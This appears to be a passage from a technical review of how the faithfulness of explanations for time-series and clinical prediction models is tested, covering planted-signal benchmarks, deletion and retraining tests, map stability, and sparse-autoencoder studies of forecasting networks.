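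They then tested ten explainers, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, on four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over its inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They report results only for networks with over 95% accuracy, which had clearly learned the signal. The choice of architecture affected precision and recall more than the choice of explainer did. Most explainers identified the informative time steps but gave high scores to almost every variable in them.

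The explainers highlighted the right cells once Ismail and colleagues removed one of the two dimensions, either by giving the whole table to an image network as a picture or by rearranging it into a series with a single variable. They concluded that the explainers mix up time and variable when a network handles both, but they could not explain why mathematically.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, can be applied to any existing explainer. It first masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. For the steps where the change exceeds a threshold, it then masks the variables one at a time and measures the change again. Each cell's final score is its time score multiplied by its variable score.

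With plain gradients on the convolutional network, rescaling raised the AUPR from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle of the series, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Both scores are still low. The method also takes much more computation, because a 48-hour stay with 17 variables would need 48 extra maps, plus 17 more for every hour that passes the threshold. The method masks cells with zeros, which suits most of these artificial series better than an unscaled hospital table.

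All ten explainers were general-purpose methods, so the benchmark doesn't show how well later methods designed for time series would have done. Those are hard to compare because, as Baer (2026) points out in *xaitimesynth*, each study builds its own planted-signal data from scratch. Baer's software package is meant to replace these separate efforts with shared, reproducible datasets.

### What the data contain and what the network used

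A planted signal shows where the data contain information, but a network may not use all of it. Suppose researchers plant the same signal in both blood-pressure sensors, and the network learns to use only the arterial line. A faithful map that highlights only the arterial line gets a recall of 0.5. A map that highlights both sensors gets perfect precision and recall, so the benchmark would rank it higher, even though the network doesn't use half of what it highlights.

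Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not need every informative cell, and Jang and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that it uses the right ones. A problem like this seems to have affected an experiment in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). In some of the series, the planted signal was a raised level lasting 30 or 60 of the 150 time steps. The explainers scored poorly because they tended to highlight the points where the level changed, not the whole raised stretch. But a network can recognise a raised stretch from its edges, so the maps may have been faithful, in which case the low scores were due to a flaw in the benchmark.

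The objection affects recall more than precision. An accurate network must use at least some of the signal, but it gains little from using cells of pure noise, except perhaps as a baseline for measuring the signal's height. A map that puts most of its weight on noise is therefore probably wrong. The low precision that Ismail and colleagues found within the right time steps is stronger evidence against the explainers than missing part of the signal would have been.

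Planted signals can also be used to test explanations of forecasts. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes artificial series with four variables, each with an even chance of containing an extra signal that influences its own future values. It uses this test alongside deletion tests on real data, because deletion tests depend on judgement calls about how to alter the inputs.

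### Deleting the important readings

Deletion tests query the network itself, so they avoid the problem of a signal that the network never used. They come in two complementary forms:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top-ranked readings})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only the top-ranked readings})$$

Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% risk of sepsis. Deleting the tenth of the readings that a saliency map ranks highest lowers the risk to 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. Deleting all the other readings instead lowers it to 70%, so sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Some researchers multiply comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, which gives 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. If a random tenth of the readings had a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.60, its combined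 score would be 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02.

Deleting many readings at once can hide their effects. If one reading raises the risk by 30 points and another lowers it by 30, deleting both leaves the risk unchanged, even though the explainer was right to rank them first. Jang and colleagues argue that this favours explainers whose top readings all push the prediction the same way. They propose deleting the readings one by one and adding up the changes:

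$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\|_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the series after the first $k$ deletions, and $F$ gives the probability of every class. Counting only the change in the risk itself, the two readings would now contribute 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. On a model that predicts death from MIMIC-III records, the two measures produced different rankings:

| Explainer | Predictions unchanged after deleting the top 10% (lower is better) | Cumulative change over 50 deletions (higher is better) |
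|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size of score | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

When Jang and colleagues ranked readings by the size of their scores, integrated gradients did worse than ExtremalMask on the first measure but much better on the second. They also point out that an explainer can inflate the cumulative measure by alternating readings that raise the prediction with readings that lower it.

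### When tests disagree

Baer and colleagues compared both kinds of test on the same artificial series. They made eight datasets, each with two classes that differed only in the strength or length of the signal, and explained two kinds of convolutional network with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. Explanations scored better on the planted-signal test for the class with the stronger or longer signal in seven of the eight datasets, but scored better on the deletion test for the other class in six. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

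The two tests therefore can't both be good measures of faithfulness, at least for these networks. Ismail and colleagues found a similar disagreement in their benchmark. They deleted cells by replacing them with fresh draws from the known background, and the explainers that caused the steepest fall in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports that deletion scores also differed between classes on four existing real datasets. A score averaged over all patients could therefore hide poor explanations for those who deteriorate. The paper also reports that the most effective replacement values varied with the dataset and the network.

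For forecasting models, test results depend heavily on the dataset. *NVExplain* (2026) tests explanations of forecasts by replacing the most important past values with their averages and counting how often the forecast's response passes a test. On electricity-transformer data, TimeSHAP passed 99.1% of the time and integrated gradients 83.8%. On data about influenza-like illness, TimeSHAP passed only 44.4% of the time and integrated gradients 76.1%. Attention weights passed 54.2% of the time on weather data, compared with 7.4% for randomly chosen values, but on exchange rates they did worse than random choices (13.3% against 17.3%).

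Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, compared nine explainers on six measures of quality. Besides deletion, these included whether the map changes, as it should, when the network's weights are randomised, and whether it stays similar when the input changes slightly. The six measures were almost uncorrelated, and no explainer was consistently best. The researchers also warn that a deletion test favours explainers that resemble it. For example, deleting a continuous stretch of time favours maps that highlight continuous stretches.

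A team that chooses the test after seeing the results could make many explainers look good. Even if the team chooses the test beforehand, that choice may account for part of a new method's advantage over other methods.

### Six explainers on hospital records

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare explainers on MIMIC-IV. They trained three models (a recurrent network called StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer) on each of three prediction tasks: death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each of the nine combinations of model and task, they explained predictions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and compared the explainers by the combined score. Chefer's method needs attention, so they could apply it to only six of the combinations.

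| Explainer | Beat random attribution | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM, a gradient method for language models | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Random attribution should be easy to beat, so the failures are more informative than the successes. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random attribution in three of nine combinations, which makes them a poor default choice for such models. LIME may have done poorly because it used only 200 altered copies per prediction, but using more would make it even slower.

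Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset would take KernelSHAP 300 hours and LIME 64 hours, and they call both computationally infeasible. That is fair for an audit of a whole population, but 300 hours is about eight seconds per patient, which a ward could tolerate for a single alarm.

Chefer's method did worst on the transformer that predicted length of stay, which was poorly trained and had an accuracy of 24%, against about 58% for the other two models. The comparison can't show whether explanations also get worse when a model loses accuracy at a new hospital, because the training and test patients came from the same source. It shows which explainers responded to the models' outputs on familiar kinds of patients, but their ranking might change under a distribution shift.

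An explanation method that does well on one type of model may not do well on another. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) finds that TimeX and TimeX++ did no better than random in deletion tests on a classifier that predicts through a small set of learned concepts.

### Retraining after deletion

Deletion tests also give the network inputs outside its training distribution, so an explainer could score well just by finding the cells whose removal produces the inputs the network handles worst.

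Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be for images. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A network trained from scratch on pictures damaged this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

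Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore adds a training step:

1. Rank the inputs of every example in the training and test sets with the explainer.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of inputs in both sets with an average value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training set, and repeat this several times to allow for random variation.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test set. The further it falls, the better the explainer.

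Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put those four last. When they removed inputs in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all twelve uninformative inputs.

However, ROAR tests a newly trained network rather than f, the network that needed explaining. In the two-sensor example, a faithful map of f ranks the arterial line first. ROAR deletes that reading everywhere and trains a new network, which learns to use the cuff and is just as accurate as before. If an explainer wrongly ranked the cuff first, the new network would use the arterial line and accuracy would again stay the same, so ROAR gives both explainers the same score. Like conditional Shapley values, it measures where the data contain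 information rather than which sensor the model uses. Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem of redundant inputs and suggest testing many levels of deletion, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy has gone. That would show that the two sensors are redundant, but not which one f uses.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) explains that retraining can also leak information. The explainer determines which inputs are deleted, so the pattern of deletions can reveal the class. If an explainer always removed lactate from patients with sepsis and pulse from the others, the retrained network could diagnose sepsis by checking which column was blank.

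ROAR also has a bias towards smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, without using the network to choose which half. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they deleted scattered pixels, but only 28% when they deleted one random rectangle, because it could no longer infer the missing pixels from their neighbours. They then blurred the attribution maps of several explainers. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. These tests used only images, but hourly readings are similar in that a network can guess one missing hour from its neighbours more easily than twelve in a row.

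*TimeSliver* (2026) adapts retraining to time series by starting from an empty series and adding the most important time steps first, on the grounds that the useful information is often spread over many steps. It averages the results over four architectures, which makes the score less dependent on one network's quirks but also makes the test less specific to the network someone wants to explain.

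### F-Fidelity

F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, changes the network less. They fine-tune a copy on inputs with random gaps, up to a fixed share β of all cells, so that it gets used to missing values. The gaps do not depend on any explainer, which prevents the leak and lets one fine-tuned copy test them all. To test a map, they delete a random subset of its top-ranked cells, never more than a share β of all cells. In an intensive-care table with 816 cells and β = 10%, the test would delete at most 81 cells, even if the map highlighted 200.

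Checking the test itself requires explainers whose correct order of faithfulness is known. The F-Fidelity paper created these by adding increasing amounts of noise to integrated-gradients maps, assuming that noisier maps are less faithful. It used LSTMs on two time-series datasets, one of human movement from 17 body sensors and one of boiler faults. On the movement data, ordinary deletion, ROAR and F-Fidelity all recovered the correct order when results were averaged over different amounts of deletion. On the boiler data, all three did well when the important readings were deleted, but they differed when only those readings were kept and others were deleted. In that case, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.22 for ordinary deletion, 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

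This is good evidence that F-Fidelity ranks maps more reliably when deletion confuses the network, though it comes from two datasets and the check assumes the original maps were reasonably faithful. Fine-tuning also changes what the test measures. A copy of f fine-tuned on inputs with many blank arterial readings will learn to use the cuff readings instead. A deletion test on the copy would give the cuff some importance, which would be correct for the copy but wrong for f.

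Ordinary deletion tests the original network on inputs unlike its training data, while retraining and fine-tuning make the inputs familiar by changing the network. An explainer that does well on both kinds of test is a safer choice than one that does well on only one.

### Maps that change within five minutes

Intensive-care models may update their predictions every few minutes, so clinicians and developers would see a new explanation map each time. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 explainers to a transformer that predicts circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. The model used 231 variables at five-minute intervals and had an AUC of 0.97. They compared the maps for two consecutive time steps in each of two patients. The maps from gradient, Shapley and occlusion methods changed sharply, although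 a patient's condition should not change much in five minutes.

Some of this change may be harmless. Suppose a model relies only on the latest blood-pressure reading. At 10:00 the map highlights the 10:00 reading, and at 10:05 it highlights the 10:05 reading. The two maps have no highlighted cell in common, but both are faithful because the model used the latest reading each time. Yadav and Subbian found that gradient and Shapley methods gave most of the credit to the current time step. Aligning the maps by the age of each reading instead of by clock time would remove this effect.

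Any remaining change could come from the explainer or from the model. A developer could run the explainer twice on the same input. If the two maps differ, the explainer is unstable, as can happen with methods such as GradientSHAP that add random noise. The developer could also use the 10:00 map for a deletion test on the 10:05 prediction. If the 10:00 map did as well as the 10:05 map, the differences between them would not matter to the prediction. If it did much worse, the model would have started to rely on different readings, and a faithful map should show that. Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye and ran neither test.

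Both pairs of time steps fell during an episode of failure, but the model's task is to predict the onset of failure in patients not already in failure. The model may therefore have had no training labels for such moments, and its behaviour there could be less stable than usual.

They report that maps from occlusion and related methods often assigned influence to readings taken after the prediction. This does show an error in the explanations, whatever the patient's condition, because the model's design prevents it from using later readings.

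Yadav and Subbian favour Dynamask and ExtremalMask because their maps change more gradually. But if an alarm depends on a single five-minute dip in blood pressure, a mask that spreads the credit over half an hour covers six readings, of which only one matters. The map would look more like a gradual illness but be less faithful. Song and colleagues' results suggest that such blurring might even improve scores on retraining tests. On MIMIC-III, ExtremalMask beat integrated gradients on one deletion measure and lost on another, so those results don't settle whether its maps are more faithful. Yadav and Subbian intend the maps for developers debugging a model, not for use at the bedside. For debugging, smoothness could be a disadvantage, because it might hide a model's erratic reactions.

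In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that a claim about stable explanations should name the attribution method or be based on several. They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and measured the overlap between the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means complete overlap. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The network InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 with the attribution method LayerCAM (an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699), but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 against 0.690).

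The evidence comes from images. Fine-tuning also changes a network's weights, so some of the movement in the maps may reflect real changes in the model. But the reversal supports the narrower point that one method's maps can't show that a model's explanations are stable in general. By the same reasoning, unstable GradientSHAP maps for two patients don't show that the circulatory-failure model is unstable.

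Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one of them is wrong, since two correct calculations can divide credit between the inputs differently, as when a model computes min(a, b). A developer who gets two conflicting maps should first check whether the methods used the same baseline and replacement values. If they did, the developer can often settle the disagreement by changing the disputed reading to another realistic value and seeing whether the prediction changes.

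## Experiments on the internal features of forecasting networks

Attribution maps score each cell of the input table separately, but a network may respond to a pattern that spans many cells, such as a steady rise in lactate over several hours. Some researchers look for such patterns in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then alter the activations that represent one pattern and check whether the forecast changes.

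### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation is usually hard to interpret because a network can store more patterns than it has activations, which researchers call superposition. With two activations, for example, a network could store three patterns as the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), as long as the patterns rarely occur together. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns by representing each activation vector with a few features from a long list, called a dictionary.

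Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six places in Chronos-T5-Large, an older relative of Chronos-2 with 710 million parameters. At each place the activations form a vector $x$ of 1,024 numbers, and the autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}},\, k\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

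The encoder, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, computes a strength for each of 8,192 features. TopK keeps the 64 largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Each column of the decoder, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training minimizes the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. It doesn't measure what the features mean or whether the forecasts depend on them, so researchers have to determine both afterwards.

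To test feature $j$, Mishra set its strength $z_j$ to zero, recomputed $\hat{x}$, substituted it for $x$ in the network, and ran the remaining layers to get a forecast. If the forecast gets worse, the later layers were probably using that feature. Like a deletion test, this can produce off-support queries, because the later layers may receive activations that no real series would cause.

### Scoring a forecast with several possible futures

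Chronos-T5 draws several possible futures for each series. Mishra scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole distribution with the value that occurred. If $y$ is that value, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

A lower CRPS is better, and the score has the same units as the data. Suppose the forecast gives 8 and 12 equal chances and the true value is 10. Draws from the forecast miss the true value by 2 on average, and two independent draws differ by 2 on average, so the CRPS is 2 − 2/2 = 1. A forecast of exactly 12 would have a CRPS of 2, which is its absolute error.

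### 392 removals from Chronos

Mishra removed features from three of the 24 blocks in the encoder, the half of Chronos that reads the history. The test series came from ETT, a standard collection of measurements from electricity transformers. The error rose in all 392 trials:

| Encoder block | Features tested | Mean rise in CRPS | Median rise | Largest rise | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
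| 5 (early) | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 |
| 11 (middle) | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 |
| 23 (last) | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 |
| 23, with more data | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 |

Mishra also labelled features by checking which ones responded to artificial series with known trends, cycles and jumps. In the middle block, the most common label was an upward jump (1,024 features), and only 45 features responded to seasonal cycles. In the last block, seasonal cycles were the most common label (1,439 features). Mishra concludes that Chronos relies more on detecting sudden changes than on recognising regular patterns. However, 82.8% of all features received no label.

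Mishra then removed features cumulatively, up to 64 at once. The error rose from 2.61 to 25.32 in the middle block and from 7.05 to 21.54 in the early block, but fell from 3.62 to 2.73 in the last block. This drop is hard to reconcile with the table, where every feature in the last block appears to help the forecast. Mishra suggests that the last block contains features that are useful for other kinds of data but harmful on ETT. If so, removing some of them one at a time should also have lowered the error, but no single removal did.

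### The missing comparison

The likeliest explanation is that each trial made two changes. It removed a feature, but it also replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. If Mishra compared each trial with the untouched network, the reported rise is

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CRPS}(x)}_{\text{cost of reconstruction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{CRPS}(\hat{x}\text{ without } j) - \mathrm{CRPS}(\hat{x})}_{\text{effect of feature } j}$$

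Reconstruction adds the same amount of error whichever feature in a block is removed. In the run with 200 features, removing any one of them raised the error by nearly the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.03. It would be strange if 200 different features all mattered equally, and a fixed increase of about 2.37 from reconstruction, plus feature effects of a few hundredths, fits the results much better. This also explains why the error was almost the same with all 200 features removed (3.58) as with one removed (3.59).

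Mishra defines the rise as the error after removal minus the "original" error, but reports neither the original error nor the error with a complete reconstruction. The starting points of the cumulative runs can't replace these figures, because each run starts with one feature already removed. The starting points also differ between blocks, whereas the unmodified network has only one error on a given set of series. Subtracting 2.37 from 3.59 gives roughly 1.2 for the original error. If that estimate is right, inserting the autoencoder in the last block nearly triples the error even with all its features in place.

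The fall from 3.62 to 2.73 may be noise. It came from 256 stretches of data with four sampled futures each, and it disappeared when Mishra used 1,024 stretches and eight futures. The standard deviation of the single-feature rises in the last block also shrank from 2.07 to 0.03, so most of the apparent differences between features there were probably noise too. Mishra describes the smaller runs as statistically limited.

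The middle block was tested only in a smaller run, but its results are harder to dismiss. A fixed error added by every removal can't explain why one removal raised the error by 38.61 and half of them raised it by 1.26 or less. However, removing all 64 features left the error at 25.32, lower than after removing the worst one alone, and the selection rule suggests that both tests used the same 64. Noise could explain this. Alternatively, removing one feature but keeping those that usually occur with it may produce activations that the later layers have never received, and removing the others too may make the activations less unusual. Chronos therefore probably depends on information that passes through the middle block, but 38.61 is a poor measure of how much one feature contributes.

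### Removing whole layers

In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict even that. They switched off whole layers in five foundation models, including Chronos, and found that the middle layers mattered least. On a standard forecasting benchmark, removing 28% of a model's attention heads, along with some other components, reduced performance by 6% or less. Because Chronos was slower to run, they tested it on simulated chaotic systems instead. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) also found blocks of layers with redundant activations.

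Both results can be true. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. Bao and colleagues removed a layer's output, leaving earlier layers' contributions in place, while Mishra changed the running total itself. If block 3 detects a jump, that information still passes through block 11, so deleting it there would harm the forecast even if block 11 had added nothing.

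Foundation models often copy a stretch of the history into the forecast, and Bao and colleagues also traced this behaviour to particular components. In Chronos, removing a single attention head that focused on a few time steps could stop the copying, whereas heads that spread their attention widely could be removed without affecting it. This finding is more informative about what a component does than a rise in average error, because we can use it to predict that the component will be harmful when the future does not repeat the past.

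### A network with little to separate

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found much weaker effects in a small forecaster. PatchTST is a transformer that cuts each series into short overlapping patches. Yıldırım trained versions with a single layer on eight benchmarks, four of them from ETT, and they came fairly close to the published three-layer version. The autoencoders worked on the intermediate activations of the feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately after attention. They minimised

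$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

where $f$ contains the feature strengths. The penalty on their sum keeps most of them at zero, so there is no need for a fixed number of active features.

If the activations contained many superposed patterns, a larger dictionary should recover more of them and so preserve the forecasts better. Yıldırım increased the dictionary from half the size of the activation vector to four times its size, which changed the forecast error by only 0.214% on average. Yıldırım also multiplied the strengths of the ten most active features by five. The forecasts moved by about 0.031 on average and never by more than 0.061, on data scaled so that each variable had a standard deviation of 1.

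Unlike Mishra, Yıldırım tested the effect of replacing the activations with a complete reconstruction. This changed the error by between −1% and +3.3%, so the autoencoders themselves did little damage. Yıldırım also switched off the whole feed-forward part. The median rise in error was 6.8%, but on the ETT datasets it was usually smaller, and in two cases the error fell. The network forecasts almost as well without this part, so no single feature in it could matter much to accuracy.

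The Electricity dataset is a better test because switching off the same part raised the error by 131% for the shortest forecasts. Even there, the smallest dictionary kept the error within 3.3% of the original. A small set of features therefore preserved nearly all the useful information in those activations, which supports Yıldırım's conclusion that a network can forecast these series well without strong superposition.

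### Size, benchmark or method

Both researchers used ETT, so the benchmark can't fully explain the difference. Model size may well contribute. Chronos-T5-Large has 24 encoder blocks and learned from many kinds of series, whereas each PatchTST had one layer, learned from one dataset and, on ETT, passed vectors of only 16 numbers between its components. A model that forecasts everything from electricity use to exchange rates has more patterns to store.

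The methods also differ in ways that would make the effects in Chronos look larger. Mishra intervened in the residual stream, which carries everything the later layers receive, while Yıldırım changed a single component, which information could bypass. Amplifying a feature is a different test from removing it, and Yıldırım measured how far the forecast moved rather than how much worse it became. Mishra's figures probably also include error from the reconstruction itself. Isolating the effect of model size would require running the same removal test at the same point in a large and a small model, and comparing each removal with the complete reconstruction.

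### Dictionaries designed for time series

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, make that last comparison. They measure the importance of feature $i$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(\hat{h}^{(-i)}), y\big) - \ell\big(f(\hat{h}), y\big)\big]$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the complete reconstruction of the activations, $\hat{h}^{(-i)}$ is the reconstruction without the feature, $f$ is the rest of the forecaster and $\ell$ is its error against the true value $y$. The cost of reconstruction is present in both terms and largely cancels.

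Their autoencoder also changes the dictionary. An ordinary dictionary can use one feature for unrelated patterns in different variables. TSAE gives all variables a shared dictionary and each variable $c$ a smaller private one:

$$\hat{h} = D^{\mathrm{sh}} z^{\mathrm{sh}} + D^{\mathrm{priv}}_c z^{\mathrm{priv}} + b$$

In hospital data, a shared feature might be a sudden rise, while a private feature might be a pattern found only in blood pressure. TSAE determines whether a feature is present separately from how strong it is. It also penalises features that switch on or off between similar neighbouring patches, so, as with Dynamask, some of the smoothness may come from the explainer rather than the forecaster.

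Liu and Xie tested selected features of PatchTST on three ETT datasets. They chose features that tracked a visible property of the series, such as its slope, and paired each with a control feature that was active about as often but tracked such properties less closely. Removing the shared features changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the others. So some features matter more than others even in PatchTST, but these ratios don't show whether either effect is large, and each comparison used only twelve examples per feature.

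The complete reconstructions also preserved the forecasts better than those of four other autoencoders, with 4.3% to 26.4% less distortion than the next best. The exception was DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, on which two of the others did better. The advantage on the other forecasters may come partly from a final training stage that directly penalises changes to the forecast, which the other autoencoders lacked.

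*Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) reports features in Chronos-2 that align with coherent patterns over time, and describes the work as an initial step. A recognisable pattern makes a feature plausible, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. Yıldırım cites earlier work in which autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features even in untrained transformers.

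### When the activations shift

A dictionary learned on the training data covers the directions in which those activations vary. New inputs can make the activations vary in other directions. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, from May 2026, puts a bound on the resulting loss. (TimeSAE, the explainer by Oublal and colleagues, decomposes the input series instead of the activations, so this bound does not apply to it directly.)

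Let $M = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$, where $h$ is the activation vector. The leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions with the most energy, meaning the largest average squared activation. Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ project onto the $r$ leading directions for the new data, and $\Pi_{\mathrm{dict}}$ onto the $r$ main directions of the dictionary. The paper calls the distance between them the faithfulness gap:

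$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\mathrm{new}} - \Pi_{\mathrm{dict}}\|_F$$

If the dictionary matched the training activations exactly, then

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\mathrm{train}}}\,\|M_{\mathrm{new}} - M_{\mathrm{train}}\|_F$$

where $\gamma_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the difference in energy between the $r$-th direction and the next one in the training data. A small change in the activations therefore opens only a small gap, provided that the training data clearly separate the important directions from the rest.

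The gap in turn limits how much of the new activations the dictionary misses. If $L$ is the energy lost by projecting them onto a given set of directions,

$$\frac{\gamma_{\mathrm{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\mathrm{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\mathrm{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\mathrm{new}}$. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers and the dictionary covers one direction. The new activations have an energy of 10 along their main direction and 1 at right angles to it, and the dictionary's direction is off by 30 degrees. Then $\Delta^2 = 2\sin^2 30° = 0.5$, and both bounds equal 2.25. The best single direction would lose 1 of the total energy of 11, and the old dictionary loses 3.25.

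Lost energy is only a proxy for faithfulness. The lost part may not affect the forecast, while a direction with little energy could determine whether an alarm sounds. Concept shift alone creates no gap in lost energy, because the same inputs still produce the same activations.

The proposed correction has two steps:

1. Rotate the dictionary so that its main directions match those of the new activations, while changing it as little as possible.
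2. Refit the features' directions by regression to reconstruct the new activations, with penalties for drifting away from the rotated dictionary or out of the new main directions.

The correction needs about 2,000 activation vectors from the new data but no outcome data. It took less than three seconds on each of the two main models, the language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. The other tests used a small artificial network and a larger language model, and none of the tests involved time series.

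On GPT-2, with prompts designed to induce false statements, the correction raised one score, which measures the effect of removing the top features, from 0.74 to 0.96. The rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but lowered the score to 0.44, so a small gap does not guarantee a faithful dictionary. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction raised the same score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

The encoder stays the same, so each feature still switches on for the same inputs and with the same strength. But its direction changes, and according to the paper, its meaning may change too. If clinicians had named a feature "falling blood pressure" before the correction, someone would need to check that the name still fitted. The correction also can't add a feature for a pattern that was absent from the training data.

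### Features of intensive-care models

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tested a dictionary of 1,280 features on five kinds of model trained on hospital data from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Each feature covers a few variables and up to four windows of time, and a separate network selects the features behind each prediction. In deletion tests that replaced each reading with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable, the method was the most faithful on four of the five kinds of model. On the fifth, STraTS, it scored 0.016, against 0.071 for temporal saliency rescaling. Removing features in order of importance also harmed the predictions more than removing them in random order.

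The time windows made the features easier to read but hardly affected faithfulness. Restricting each feature to a few variables had a much larger effect, since the faithfulness score fell by 58% to 75% without that restriction. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 feature labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. These ratings are evidence that the labels are plausible, but some of that plausibility comes from the design, because a language model wrote the labels and the training encouraged each feature to stay within one organ system.

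Yeo and colleagues also took a dictionary for a model that predicts death, trained on MIMIC-III, and applied it without retraining to later patients from MIMIC-IV. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.149 to 0.130, the score for attention weights barely changed (0.100 to 0.097), and the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. Integrated gradients lost far more of its faithfulness than the dictionary did, even though the dictionary was the only one of these explainers with learned parts of its own that could become outdated. The shift was mild, since both databases come from the same Boston hospital and the model's AUC stayed at about 0.86.

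## Explanations measured before and after a real shift

Yeo and colleagues scored an explainer built on older hospital records, then scored it again on newer ones. This is the most direct way to find out whether explanations hold under distribution shift. The researcher keeps the predictor and the explainer fixed, changes the dataset, hospital or population, and measures explanation quality again in the same way.

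An explanation's score can fall after a shift without the explanation getting worse. Ozechi trained an isolation forest, a tree-based detector of unusual records, on the earliest 60% of a set of payment transactions and divided the rest into four successive periods. In each period, 54% to 70% of the 376 inputs had a significantly different distribution from the training data, but two tests showed no sign of concept shift. Replacing the five highest-ranked inputs changed the detector's score by 3.49% in the first period and 3.17% in the last, a relative fall of 9.1%.

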